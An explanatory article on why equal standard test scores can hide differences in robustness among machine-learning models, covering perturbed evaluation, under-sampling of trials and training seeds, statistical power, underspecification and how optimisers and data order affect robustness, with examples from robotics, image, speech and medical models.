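# Why standard test scores can hide differences in robustness, and how to test so that they show

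## Nominal performance, perturbed performance and too small an evaluation

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two robot-control models, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, in simulation. Each model completed 95.00 percent of its tasks in the ordinary test. When the researchers then interfered with the camera images, instructions, position sensors, motor commands and scene, GR00T-N1.7 completed 57.38 percent and AVA-VLA completed 49.67 percent.

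Developers usually test a machine-learning model on cases that resemble its training data and report the average score. That score does not measure robustness, which is the ability to keep working when the inputs or surroundings change. Measuring robustness requires further tests that deliberately introduce such changes, and these tests can easily be too small to show a real difference between two models.

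### Two averages over two distributions

A training method consists of the data, network architecture, objective, optimiser and all their settings. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples, so the same method produces a different model with each new seed. One model trained with one method and one seed is called a training run. An evaluator who tests a single model has tested only one of the many runs the method could have produced.

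The nominal distribution, P, is the distribution the training data came from. Each test case from P pairs an input x with its correct answer y. For a robot, x is a task with a starting arrangement of objects, and the answer is right if the robot reaches the goal.

A perturbation is a specified change to the input, the instruction or the surroundings that leaves the correct answer or the goal the same. For example, adding artificial fog to a photograph of a frog doesn't change its correct label. Severity is the strength of the change. A condition is either one perturbation at one severity or the unperturbed test. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C, a well-known image test of this type, by applying 15 kinds of corruption at five severities to the photographs of ImageNet, a standard object-recognition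 dataset. This gives 75 perturbed conditions. A trial is one scored attempt by one model at one test case under one condition.

Write u for the score of a trial, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and T(x, s) for the input x after perturbation T at severity s. A model f then has two averages:

Nominal performance: N(f) = E[ u(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) from P.

Perturbed performance: M(f) = E[ u(f(T(x, s)), y) ], with (x, y) from P and (T, s) from Q.

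E is the average over all cases the distributions can produce. Both lines use the same score and differ only in the source of the inputs. Where a perturbation acts on a robot's motor commands or on the objects around it, f(T(x, s)) stands for the whole disturbed attempt. N is also called clean, standard or in-distribution performance.

Q is the mix of perturbations and severities, which the evaluator has to choose. Hendrycks and Dietterich define theirs as an approximation of how often each corruption occurs in the world, but in practice benchmark designers mostly give every perturbation equal weight. Chen and colleagues do this with 22 perturbations. Ten of these affect vision and two affect the physical scene, so vision makes up 45 percent of their perturbed score and the scene 9 percent. The same models would get different scores with a different Q, so a perturbed score means little until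 its mix is known. Research on adversarial examples replaces the average over Q with a minimum by looking for the most damaging small change to each input, tailored to the model under attack. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

### The drop and the robustness gap

The drop is the fall from nominal to perturbed performance within one model, N − M. The robustness gap is the difference in perturbed performance between two training methods. It is easy to take one for the other, and they can favour opposite sides, as in this invented case:

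| Training method | Nominal (%) | Perturbed (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 | 35 |
| B | 80 | 52 | 28 |

A's success rate under perturbation is 8 points higher than B's, so A is the better choice for bad conditions, even though B looks more robust when judged by its smaller drop. The drop alone can mislead because a model that fails every trial has a drop of zero.

The same conflict appears in real data. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared ResNet-50, an image classifier, with the older and less accurate AlexNet. Averaged over the corruption types, ResNet-50's error on corrupted images was 76.7 percent of AlexNet's, a clear improvement. But its increase in error from clean to corrupted images was 105.0 percent of AlexNet's, which is slightly worse. They concluded that classifiers had become more accurate between AlexNet and ResNet-50, but that robustness itself had hardly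 improved. Someone choosing a classifier for foggy pictures would still pick ResNet-50, because it makes fewer errors on corrupted images overall.

A line of algebra shows when the conflict can arise. Writing D for the drop,

M(A) − M(B) = [N(A) − N(B)] + [D(B) − D(A)].

If the nominal scores tie, the first bracket is zero and the robustness gap equals the difference in drops. The robots at the start had tied nominal scores, and their drops of 37.62 and 45.33 points differ by 7.71 points, the same as the difference between their perturbed scores. When the nominal scores differ, you can't tell from the drops alone which method does better under perturbation.

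### Four ways to sample too little

A robustness gap is an average over perturbations, severities, test cases and training runs, but evaluators see only a sample of each. Evaluation under-sampling means using too few conditions, trials, training runs or severities to reveal a real difference.

An evaluation is most plainly too small when it leaves out conditions. On clean ImageNet photographs, AlexNet has an error rate of 43.5 percent and SqueezeNet, a much smaller network, 41.8 percent. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, SqueezeNet also makes about 3 percent fewer errors than AlexNet under fog and under changes of brightness, but 34 percent more under JPEG compression. An evaluator who had tried only fog and brightness would have put SqueezeNet slightly ahead, and testing on more foggy photographs would not have changed that. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional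 Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) give a general rule that robustness claims about agents that learn by trial and error should extend only to the parts of the interaction that were changed in testing. Success under altered visuals, for instance, is not evidence of robustness to altered physics. None of the selected studies that they mapped changed how the agent observes its surroundings.

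An evaluator can also pick the right conditions but run too few trials in each. This is usual in robotics, where each trial takes minutes on a real machine. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark on physical robots, reports that evaluators customarily run 10 to 20 attempts per policy (the trained controller), while estimating a single success rate to within five percentage points takes about 380. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, quotes a warning that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". Even a large total can leave few trials per condition if it covers many conditions. Chen and colleagues ran 13,200 perturbed trials per model, but only 200 for each perturbation at each severity.

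The shortage that evaluators most often overlook is too few training runs, because the results of a single run don't show how much scores vary between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of recipes for training language models, points out that concluding recipe A is better than recipe B because it scored higher assumes a second run of A would score the same. When the researchers changed only the seed, the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the error bar that papers usually quote.

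The variation can be far larger away from the nominal distribution. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small networks that differed only in their seeds on statements about the positions of cities. They then trained each network on a new task, working out the angle between two lines that join cities. In each training case for this task, the cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. On new cases of the same kind, the median network got 89 percent right. On cases that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 percent, and the networks that failed had fitted the unmixed cases as well as those that succeeded. Only 15 of the 278 reached 30 percent on the mixed cases, so an evaluator with one run would have had about one chance in twenty of seeing one of them. (Mixing the groups creates new test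 cases instead of altering old ones, so this is a shift in the data and not strictly a perturbation.) When a training procedure can return many models with equal nominal performance but different behaviour elsewhere, the situation is called underspecification.

The opening pair has this weakness because Chen and colleagues tested one published version of each model. Their five "evaluation seeds" vary the trial, not the training. The 7.71 points are therefore good evidence about two particular models but much weaker evidence about the methods behind them.

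An evaluation can also test too few levels of severity. At a mild setting, every model may succeed in nearly every trial, so the scores bunch together near the top, a loss of information that statisticians call a ceiling effect. At a very severe setting, every model fails and the scores bunch together at the bottom. Under the mildest motion blur in Chen and colleagues' test, the policy OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5 percent of its unperturbed success rate and another, TBD-VLA, kept about 68 percent, which looks like a modest difference. Under the strongest blur, OpenVLA-OFT kept 2.2 percent and TBD-VLA still kept about 68 percent.

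The severity also affects how much the training seed appears to matter. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks that differed only in their seed to spot frost in images of Mars. They measured certified robustness, the share of images for which a program can prove that no change up to a given size alters the network's answer. The standard deviation between networks (the typical distance from their mean) was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six sizes they list, and 11.8 points at the largest. The program had five minutes per image, so part of this spread may reflect how easy a network is to verify rather than how robust it is.

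### What more nominal trials can repair

Running more of the ordinary test, the easiest response to doubt about a score, only fixes a shortage of trials in the nominal condition. In the two averages above, N(f) contains neither T nor s, so more cases from P make the estimate of N more precise but leave M exactly as uncertain as before. The extra results also come from the same trained model, so they add no training runs.

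In the robot example, a score of 95 percent on 200 clean trials has a margin of about three points either way if the trials are independent, so the tie is only approximate. With 100,000 clean trials the margin would shrink to about 0.14 points, but the evaluators would still not know how either model performs when the camera blurs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the ordinary test as a contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution. For properties outside that contract, it uses stress tests, each of which probes one property that the nominal test does not check.

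### Confidence intervals, significance and power

Even within a single condition, chance moves the measured score away from the true one. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range around the measured score that allows for this. If evaluators repeated the evaluation many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true score, provided the assumptions behind the calculation hold. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated robot benchmark, reports that near a success rate of 50 percent, ten trials leave a margin of about 30 percentage points either way, and 100 trials about 10.

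One of those assumptions is about what the evaluators would repeat. An interval from 100 trials of one model covers the variation between repeated tests of that model, but not the variation between repeated training runs. An interval for a training method has to cover both.

Suppose method A succeeds in 14 of 20 trials and method B in 10 of 20. The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equal and every other assumption of the test held. Here it is about 0.2. By convention, a result is "statistically significant" when P is 0.05 or less, so this one is not. If A had succeeded in 140 of 200 trials and B in 100 of 200, the difference would still be 20 percentage points, but P would be below 0.0001. A non-significant result therefore does not prove that two methods are equal, and in a small evaluation even a large difference is often non-significant.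 *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists mistaking non-significance for equality among 25 common misreadings. Another is the belief that two methods cannot differ significantly if their confidence intervals overlap. They can, so it is better to compute a confidence interval for the difference itself.

Experts make such mistakes too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found widespread misunderstanding in every group, including statisticians and research methods teachers.

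Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. Evaluators can calculate it from the design before the first trial. If A's true success rate is 70 percent and B's is 50 percent, 20 trials of each will give a significant result roughly 25 percent of the time, and 200 trials of each about 98 percent of the time. Many researchers aim for 80 percent power, but even then, as Greenland and colleagues point out, if two studies test for a real difference, one will be significant and the other not about one time in three.

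Statistical power always refers to a particular difference in a particular condition. If two methods have equal nominal performance, a correct test on nominal data will still give a significant result about 5 percent of the time, as a false alarm. That rate is the same whether the test uses a hundred trials or a million, and however much the methods differ under perturbation.

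## How equal nominal scores can conceal unequal robustness

Two models can score equally on nominal data but differ under perturbation for several reasons. The data may never vary in some direction, so a model's behaviour along it doesn't affect the score. Accuracy ignores how close each right answer came to being wrong. Hard cases may be too rare to move an average. A controller that keeps to its usual path never has to recover from a mistake. When many models tie, details of training such as the optimiser or the order of the data determine which one the developer gets.

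### Directions in which the data never vary

Suppose a model must predict a number y from two inputs, x1 and x2. In the nominal data, x2 is always 0 and y = x1 + e, where e is random noise of variance 0.25 that no model can predict. Because x2 is 0, every predictor of the form x1 + a·x2 gives the same output whatever the weight a. Each therefore has a mean squared error of 0.25, and no amount of nominal data can distinguish a = 0 from a = 2.

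Now suppose the sensors deteriorate and add independent noise of variance 0.25 to both inputs, while y stays the same. The noise in x1 adds 0.25 to every predictor's error, and the noise in x2 adds 0.25a². The error becomes 0.50 for a = 0 and 1.50 for a = 2.

Nearly equal nominal scores can also hide a difference in robustness. If x2 varies a little in the nominal data, with variance 0.001 and no correlation with x1 or e, then a = 2 raises the nominal error by 0.001 × 2², or 0.004. With the sensor noise, the same weight raises the error by 1.004, about 250 times as much.

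With many inputs, a covariance matrix Σ records how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. Let the inputs have mean zero, let y = w*ᵀx + e with noise of variance σ², and let a model predict wᵀx. If a perturbation adds independent noise with covariance matrix Γ to the inputs, then

Nominal error = σ² + (w − w*)ᵀ Σ (w − w*)

Perturbed error = nominal error + wᵀ Γ w.

The nominal error scales each mistake in w by the variance of the data in that direction. If Σv = 0 for some direction v, a model can add any multiple of v to its weights without changing its nominal error, but the term wᵀΓw still depends on which multiple it adds.

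Genetics supplies a real case of inputs that hardly vary independently. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait from many genetic variants, and people inherit many of these variants together, so one can stand in for another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of representatives from the clusters of correlated variants. The scores performed about equally well on British test data. On data from participants outside the "British" group, their performance varied far more, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135. (A new population is a shift in the data and not strictly a perturbation.)

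### Right answers with small margins

A classifier gives every class a score and outputs the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong classes. The answer is right whenever the margin is positive, so accuracy depends only on the margin's sign.

Suppose model A's margins follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and model B's have mean 4 and standard deviation 2. Zero is two standard deviations below both means, so both models are 97.7 percent accurate. A perturbation that lowers every margin by 1.5 reduces A's accuracy to 69 percent and B's to 89 percent.

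This holds only if the perturbation lowers both models' margins by the same amount. Doubling all of A's scores would also produce margins with mean 4 and standard deviation 2, without changing any of its answers. The perturbation would then lower those margins by 3, and accuracy would still fall to 69 percent. So a large margin protects a model only if its scores change little, relative to the margin, when the input changes. The Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity as the largest possible ratio of the change in the scores to the change in the input.

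### Hard cases that barely count in the average

Suppose glare affects 0.5 percent of the photographs in a nominal test. Model A fails on 80 percent of these and model B on 20 percent, and both fail on 2 percent of the rest. A's overall accuracy is 97.61 percent and B's is 97.91 percent. The gap equals the share of photographs with glare times the difference in failure rates on them, or 0.005 × 60 = 0.3 percentage points. If the camera's owner then moves it to a window where glare affects 30 percent of photographs, the gap grows to 18 points.

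Here the nominal data do contain the evidence, and the averaging hides it. The remedy is a stratified evaluation, which reports a separate score for each subgroup of cases. But a nominal test of 1,000 photographs would contain only about five with glare, too few for a useful score, so the evaluator has to collect more of them or add glare artificially. (Failures much rarer than this need other methods.)

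### Controllers that keep to their usual path

A controller's outputs affect its next inputs. If it works well, it stays near its usual path, so ordinary runs contain few situations it would have to recover from.

Suppose two robot policies learned by imitating recorded demonstrations. On states from new demonstrations, each chooses a wrong action 0.1 percent of the time, so both score 99.9 percent. After a mistake, the first policy returns to the path in one step and the second never returns. Over a run of 100 steps, the first spends an average of 0.1 steps off the path and the second 4.9. For small error rates, a policy that can't recover spends roughly εT²/2 of its T steps off the path, where ε is the error rate per step, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the number of steps off the path.

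Complete runs would show this difference in a large enough test. But if neither policy ever erred on the usual path, even their complete runs would be equally good until something disturbed the robot. After a single push at a random moment, the first policy would lose one step and the second would lose about half the run.

A stronger result from control theory is that even the best possible nominal score doesn't guarantee robustness. A linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller minimises a long-run weighted average of squared errors and control effort in a linear system with random disturbances and noisy measurements. It uses a Kalman filter to estimate the system's state from the measurements, then computes commands from that estimate. Its gain margin is the range of actuator strengths, relative to the strength the designer assumed, over which the system remains stable. Optimal controllers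 that observe the state exactly were known to have guaranteed margins, but *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG controllers have no such guarantee.

His counterexample has two state variables and one command. Write m for the true strength of the actuator divided by the assumed strength, f for the gain of the feedback rule and d for the gain of the filter. A worked version of the proof, *no gain margins lqg* (2017), derives two conditions without which the system is unstable:

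1 + (1 − m)df > 0

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0.

With d = f = 10, the first condition fails once m exceeds 1.01 and the second once m drops below 0.92, so an actuator slightly more than 1 percent too strong makes the system unstable. With d = f = 10,000, an excess of one part in a million is enough to make it unstable. The gain f rises as the designer gives errors more weight relative to effort, and d rises with the size of the disturbances, so ordinary design choices can shrink the margin without limit. If the controller could measure the state exactly, the same system with f = 10 would be stable for every m from 0.4 upwards.

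Each of these LQG controllers has the lowest nominal cost any controller could achieve. A designer who compared controllers by nominal cost alone would choose the fragile one. Doyle's result means that optimality is no evidence of robustness. Not every LQG controller is fragile, but designers have to check the margins of each design.

### Underspecification and structural failure

The unused input x2 is a small example of underspecification, because nothing in the nominal data favours the robust predictor over the many others with the same score.

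Epidemic forecasting is an example with two unknowns. In a standard model of an outbreak, β is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease and D is the average number of days they remain infectious. Nearly everyone is still susceptible at first, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Yet about 30 percent of the population is infected at once at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with about 4.5 percent at the peak of the second.

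D'Amour and colleagues simulated outbreaks of this kind and fitted the model to the early counts. The starting value they gave D determined the forecast, and forecasts that fitted the early data identically could have peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Researchers could resolve the ambiguity by measuring how long patients stay infectious, but not by counting early infections more precisely.

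They also analysed a simple neural network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so that training sets only the second layer. In the limit of very large networks and datasets, two such networks with different random first layers have the same nominal error. But for each network, some small constant shift of the inputs roughly triples its error while barely affecting the other's. Neither network is more robust than the other, because each has its own weak direction. A test that uses a perturbation tailored to one model will therefore make any other model look more robust than it is.

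D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which a predictor must rely on a misleading feature to get the best nominal score. For example, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on surgical ink, which appeared around lesions that doctors had already judged cancerous. Those doctors may have used information missing from the photographs. If so, the ink carries information that the rest of the image does not, and a network that ignored it would get a worse nominal score. But the network is supposed to help with the diagnosis, before anyone has drawn on the skin.

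A small change to the two-input example shows this. Let y = x1 + h + e, where h has variance 1 and is not among the inputs, and let x2 equal h in the nominal data. The predictor with a = 1 has a nominal error of 0.25, and the one with a = 0 has 1.25. If x2 later keeps the same variance but becomes independent of h, the errors become 2.25 and 1.25 respectively. The predictor with the lower nominal error is therefore the worse one after the shift, whereas under underspecification the nominal errors are equal.

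Retraining with different seeds helps to tell the two problems apart. If the data force every good model to use the ink, the retrained models should all share the defect. If the cause is underspecification, models with equal nominal scores can fail to very different degrees. Repairing a structural failure always lowers nominal performance, but underspecification can often be repaired with almost no loss.

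Changing only the seed can still mislead, because a training method may consistently produce one kind of solution among those that score equally. All its runs will then share a weakness that the data did not make unavoidable. An evaluator has to change the method as well as the seed to detect this.

### How training selects among tied models

Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight. When x2 is always 0, changing a does not affect the error, so the gradient for a is zero and a keeps its initial value. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) derives this for linear models with any number of unused directions. With random initial weights, the more unused directions there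 are, the more they add to the worst-case error.

Regularisation adds a term to the training objective that discourages some solutions. A common form, weight decay, penalises the sum of the squared weights. Suppose x1 has variance 1 and the penalty is 0.01 times that sum. Training to the optimum then brings a to 0 from any starting value and lowers the weight on x1 from 1 to 0.990. The nominal error rises by about 0.0001. If a would otherwise have stayed at 2, the error under sensor noise falls from 1.50 to about 0.50. Starting a at 0 would also remove its effect in this linear model, but a deep network with all its weights at zero cannot learn properly.

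The choice of optimiser matters because optimisers update the weights differently. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so weights with small gradients can still take large steps. If these optimisers use only the current gradient instead of running estimates, they reduce to sign gradient descent, in which every weight moves by the same amount and the gradient determines only the direction.

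An example with two pixels shows the effect. The first pixel is always three times as bright as the second, so every input has the form (3t, t), and the correct output is 10t. Any weights with 3w1 + w2 = 10 fit perfectly. If both weights start at zero, the gradient for w1 is always three times the gradient for w2, and gradient descent reaches (3, 1). Sign gradient descent raises both weights equally and reaches (2.5, 2.5) to within one step. Neither solution makes a nominal error. But if independent noise of variance 0.25 is added to each pixel, the gradient descent solution has a mean squared error of 0.25 × (3² + 1²) = 2.5, and the sign gradient descent solution has one of 0.25 × (2.5² + 2.5²) = 3.125. Gradient descent found the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights because it never moved in the direction in which the data do not vary.

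Ma and colleagues analyse a version with three inputs, for the low, middle and high frequencies of a signal. (In an image, low frequencies are broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies are fine detail.) The highest frequency is always absent from their data. They measure robustness by the largest error that an input change of length ε can cause. For a model with no nominal error, this is (ε²/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Gradient descent and sign gradient descent both reach a nominal error near zero, but sign gradient descent puts more weight on the absent frequency. In a numerical run, its worst-case error was about 15 percent higher than gradient descent's. The derivation assumes that the true weights are large compared with the initial ones and that most of the signal's energy is at low frequencies.

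An earlier analysis, *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), also found adaptive methods less robust. In the learning problem it used, the adaptive solution generalises worse too, so the nominal score would have given some warning.

### Stochastic gradient descent against adaptive optimisers

To see whether the effect occurs in real networks, Ma and colleagues trained image classifiers on seven datasets with Adam, RMSProp and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. They tuned the learning rate for each optimiser and averaged the results of three training runs. One of the larger gaps appeared on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, when they added random noise to every pixel:

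| Imagenette test images | SGD (%) | Adam (%) | RMSProp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 89.44 | 89.75 | 89.77 |
| Noise variance 0.01 | 84.83 | 71.84 | 73.25 |
| Noise variance 0.05 | 67.23 | 29.05 | 28.28 |
| Noise variance 0.1 | 50.21 | 17.72 | 17.16 |

The optimisers' scores differ by a third of a point on unperturbed images and by nearly 40 points at the middle noise level. SGD has the slightly lower nominal score, so a developer who chose by that score would have picked one of the fragile models.

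The gap was much smaller on some of the other datasets. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, SGD led Adam by 2.4 points at the strongest noise. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Adam scored higher than SGD at the weakest noise (98.86 to 98.59 percent) but lower at the strongest (89.33 to 95.64 percent). An evaluator who tested only the weakest noise would have drawn the wrong conclusion about stronger noise.

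Two further experiments connect these results to the unused directions of the linear model. Ma and colleagues first removed more than half of the frequency components from the training images. The resulting classifiers still did well on the original test images, so much of the frequency content is unnecessary for a good nominal score. The researchers then divided the frequencies into ten bands and added equally strong noise to one band at a time. Noise in the lowest band harmed all the models about equally. Noise in higher bands did little harm to the models trained with SGD, but on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it badly harmed those trained with the two adaptive optimisers.

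The explanation based on weight size is less certain. For deep networks, Ma and colleagues replace weight size with an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, which they get by multiplying the constants of the individual layers. Networks trained with SGD have the lowest bound on all seven datasets, as the theory predicts, but the bound is a poor predictor of the size of the robustness gap. On CIFAR-100, Adam's bound is only 4 percent higher than SGD's, while its average accuracy under perturbation is 10 points lower. Such a bound can be far above the true constant, and it does not account for the margins.

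The main experiments also left out weight decay and batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network. With batch normalisation, SGD still led Adam on Imagenette at the middle noise level, by 46.18 to 24.30 percent, although its nominal accuracy was now 2.5 points lower. SGD's lead over Adam at the strongest noise shrank to 2.7 points when the researchers trained only the final part of a large pretrained vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

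The ranking of optimisers can also change with the architecture. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of classifier on ImageNet and tested them on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. SGD was more accurate than Adam with ResNet-18, a convolutional network (31.85 versus 28.49 percent), but less accurate with a small vision transformer (49.22 versus 54.12 percent). Muon, a newer optimiser that equalises the size of its steps across the independent directions of each weight matrix, was the most accurate with both, at 32.17 and 55.84 percent. These accuracies are for corrupted images only, so differences in nominal accuracy may explain part of the gaps.

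Their theory does hold nominal performance fixed, and it links the optimiser to the margin. In their model, classes form groups, as breeds of dog do, and each input has one feature shared with its group and one unique to its class. A linear classifier can reduce its training loss (the measure of error that training minimises) by separating the groups or by separating the classes within them. The margin depends on the separation within groups, because the strongest wrong answer is another class in the same group. With 99 classes per group and equally strong features, a simplified Adam increases the separation between groups 100 times as fast as the separation within them. For Muon the ratio is 10. Muon therefore has the larger margin at any given training loss.

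Muon's advantage also depends on the model and on the optimiser it is compared with. In adversarial training, where a model is trained on inputs deliberately altered to cause errors, *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) found Muon well ahead of AdamW, a variant of Adam. Muon was competitive with SGD in several comparisons but behind it on vision transformers. The evidence supports the claim that the choice of optimiser can create a robustness gap, but not a fixed ranking of optimisers.

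### The order of the training data

Training runs with identical settings can reach different solutions because of the order of the training examples. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) studied networks that judge whether two shapes are the same. All runs started from the same pretrained weights, so the grouping of examples into batches was the only source of randomness. In the two set-ups that generalised best, most of the five seeds did well on three test sets unlike the training data, but one or two did much worse on all three.

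Initial weights seem to matter about as much as data order. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) varied the two separately. Neither affected nominal accuracy, but each could change accuracy outside the training distribution, by over 90 percent in the most extreme case.

The same thing happens in a speech recogniser built on a language model. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted one to 460 hours of recorded audiobooks six times, each with a different random seed. All six runs started from the same weights and were meant to differ only in data order and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on new audiobook recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recorded speech.

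To isolate the cause, the researchers repeated four of the runs without dropout. Between 78 and 96 percent of the variation between seeds remained, depending on how they measured unequal performance across groups of speakers. That points to data order as the cause, although they did not rule out small differences in how the processors rounded and added numbers. Training on a larger and more varied 960-hour set reduced the variation in most of these measures but did not eliminate it.

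The nominal score did not help in choosing among the six models, because the model with the lowest error rate on the audiobooks had the highest error rate on Common Voice.

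## Image and text classifiers

Seed experiments like the one on speech recognisers began with image and text classifiers in 2019 and 2020. Researchers trained the same classifier many times with different seeds, checked that the standard test scores agreed, and then ran stress tests. Later studies measured how much of the variation was real and compared training methods as well as seeds.

### Fifty copies of one image classifier

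D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images, and fine-tuned it (continued its training) on ImageNet 30 times, starting each run from the same pretrained weights. They then tested all 80 networks on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C at the highest severity, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied positions and settings. The table gives the mean accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between runs.

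| Test images | ResNet-50 (%) | BiT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unperturbed | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 runs varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on clean ones. The limited size of the test can't explain this, because each corrupted set has 50,000 images, and chance in individual answers would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points at this accuracy.

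Pretraining on far more data made BiT much more accurate on every test, but its runs still differed. They differed most under changed contrast, while ResNet-50's runs differed most under pixelation. Under changed brightness, the runs of each network had similar accuracy, so an evaluator who tested several seeds on brightness alone would have wrongly concluded that the seed hardly matters.

Across networks, scores on each corruption showed little correlation with nominal scores or with scores on other corruptions. The 95 percent confidence intervals for these correlations all included zero. With 50 networks, such an interval extends about 0.28 either side of zero, so the experiment could have missed a modest correlation. Scores on ObjectNet were somewhat related to nominal accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT.

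Because the differences between runs are real, a developer can benefit from using a stress test to choose among them. The usual alternative is to average the predictions of several networks, which raises nominal accuracy. But on pixelated images, even averaging the predictions of all 50 ResNet-50 networks did not beat the best single network.

### Noise in the nominal score

The correlations are weak partly because the small differences between runs in standard test scores are mostly noise. D'Amour and colleagues compared the spread of scores with the spread expected if errors fell at random among the networks. The ResNet-50 runs varied about as much as expected on ImageNet (P = 0.20), but more than expected on ObjectNet (P = 0.002).

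Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, studied the question with far more networks, training 60,000 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves, and the quarter of the networks that scored best on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second. Choosing a seed by its score on one set of nominal images therefore gave almost no advantage on another.

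Jordan estimated the real differences between networks by calculating how much their scores would vary if their mistakes on different images were independent, and counting only the variation beyond that. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the measured scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but the estimated standard deviation of their true accuracies was only about 0.03 points.

Jordan then applied the method to 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Their true accuracies on ordinary ImageNet photographs had a standard deviation of 0.034 points. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of object, the standard deviation was 0.257 points, more than seven times as large. Jordan could not explain why real differences appear when the test data differ from the training data.

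Picking the run with the best nominal score usually achieves nothing, because the runs are nearly equal on nominal data, although they can still differ on other data. Sometimes the nominal accuracies do vary more. When Jordan fine-tuned the large version of the language model BERT on a small dataset of paraphrases, the true nominal accuracies had a standard deviation of about 2 points.

### Medical images, records and genes

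D'Amour and colleagues also tested medical models. The first detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned it ten times with different seeds on pictures from American and Indian clinics, then tested each version on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured performance by the probability that a model ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one.

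This measure varied more between runs on the unseen camera than on the standard test. Smaller samples produce more variable scores, and the unseen camera supplied only 287 test cases, against 3,712 in the standard test, but a test that allowed for the sample sizes still found a difference (one-sided P = 0.007). Two of the models had nearly identical calibration (the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the unseen one.

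The evidence from a second model, which classifies skin conditions, is weaker. Its ten runs varied more within some skin types than overall. The researchers shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation small groups would produce by chance, and only one of four groups stood out (P = 0.03). With four independent groups and no real effect, at least one result that extreme would occur about 11 percent of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

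A third model predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. The researchers trained 15 versions, using five seeds for each of three network designs, and all had similar scores on the standard test data. They then shifted the recorded times of day in the test data and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, because the timing and choice of tests partly reflect hospital routine rather than the patient's condition. Scores fell and varied more across the 15 versions. Two versions that differed only in their seed changed their decisions at mostly different points in patients' stays.

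This perturbation is imperfect, because kidney function varies during the day and the removed tests carry some medical information. But when the researchers trained a version without timestamps, it performed just as well on the standard test. The model therefore did not need the time of day to perform well, which points to underspecification rather than a structural failure.

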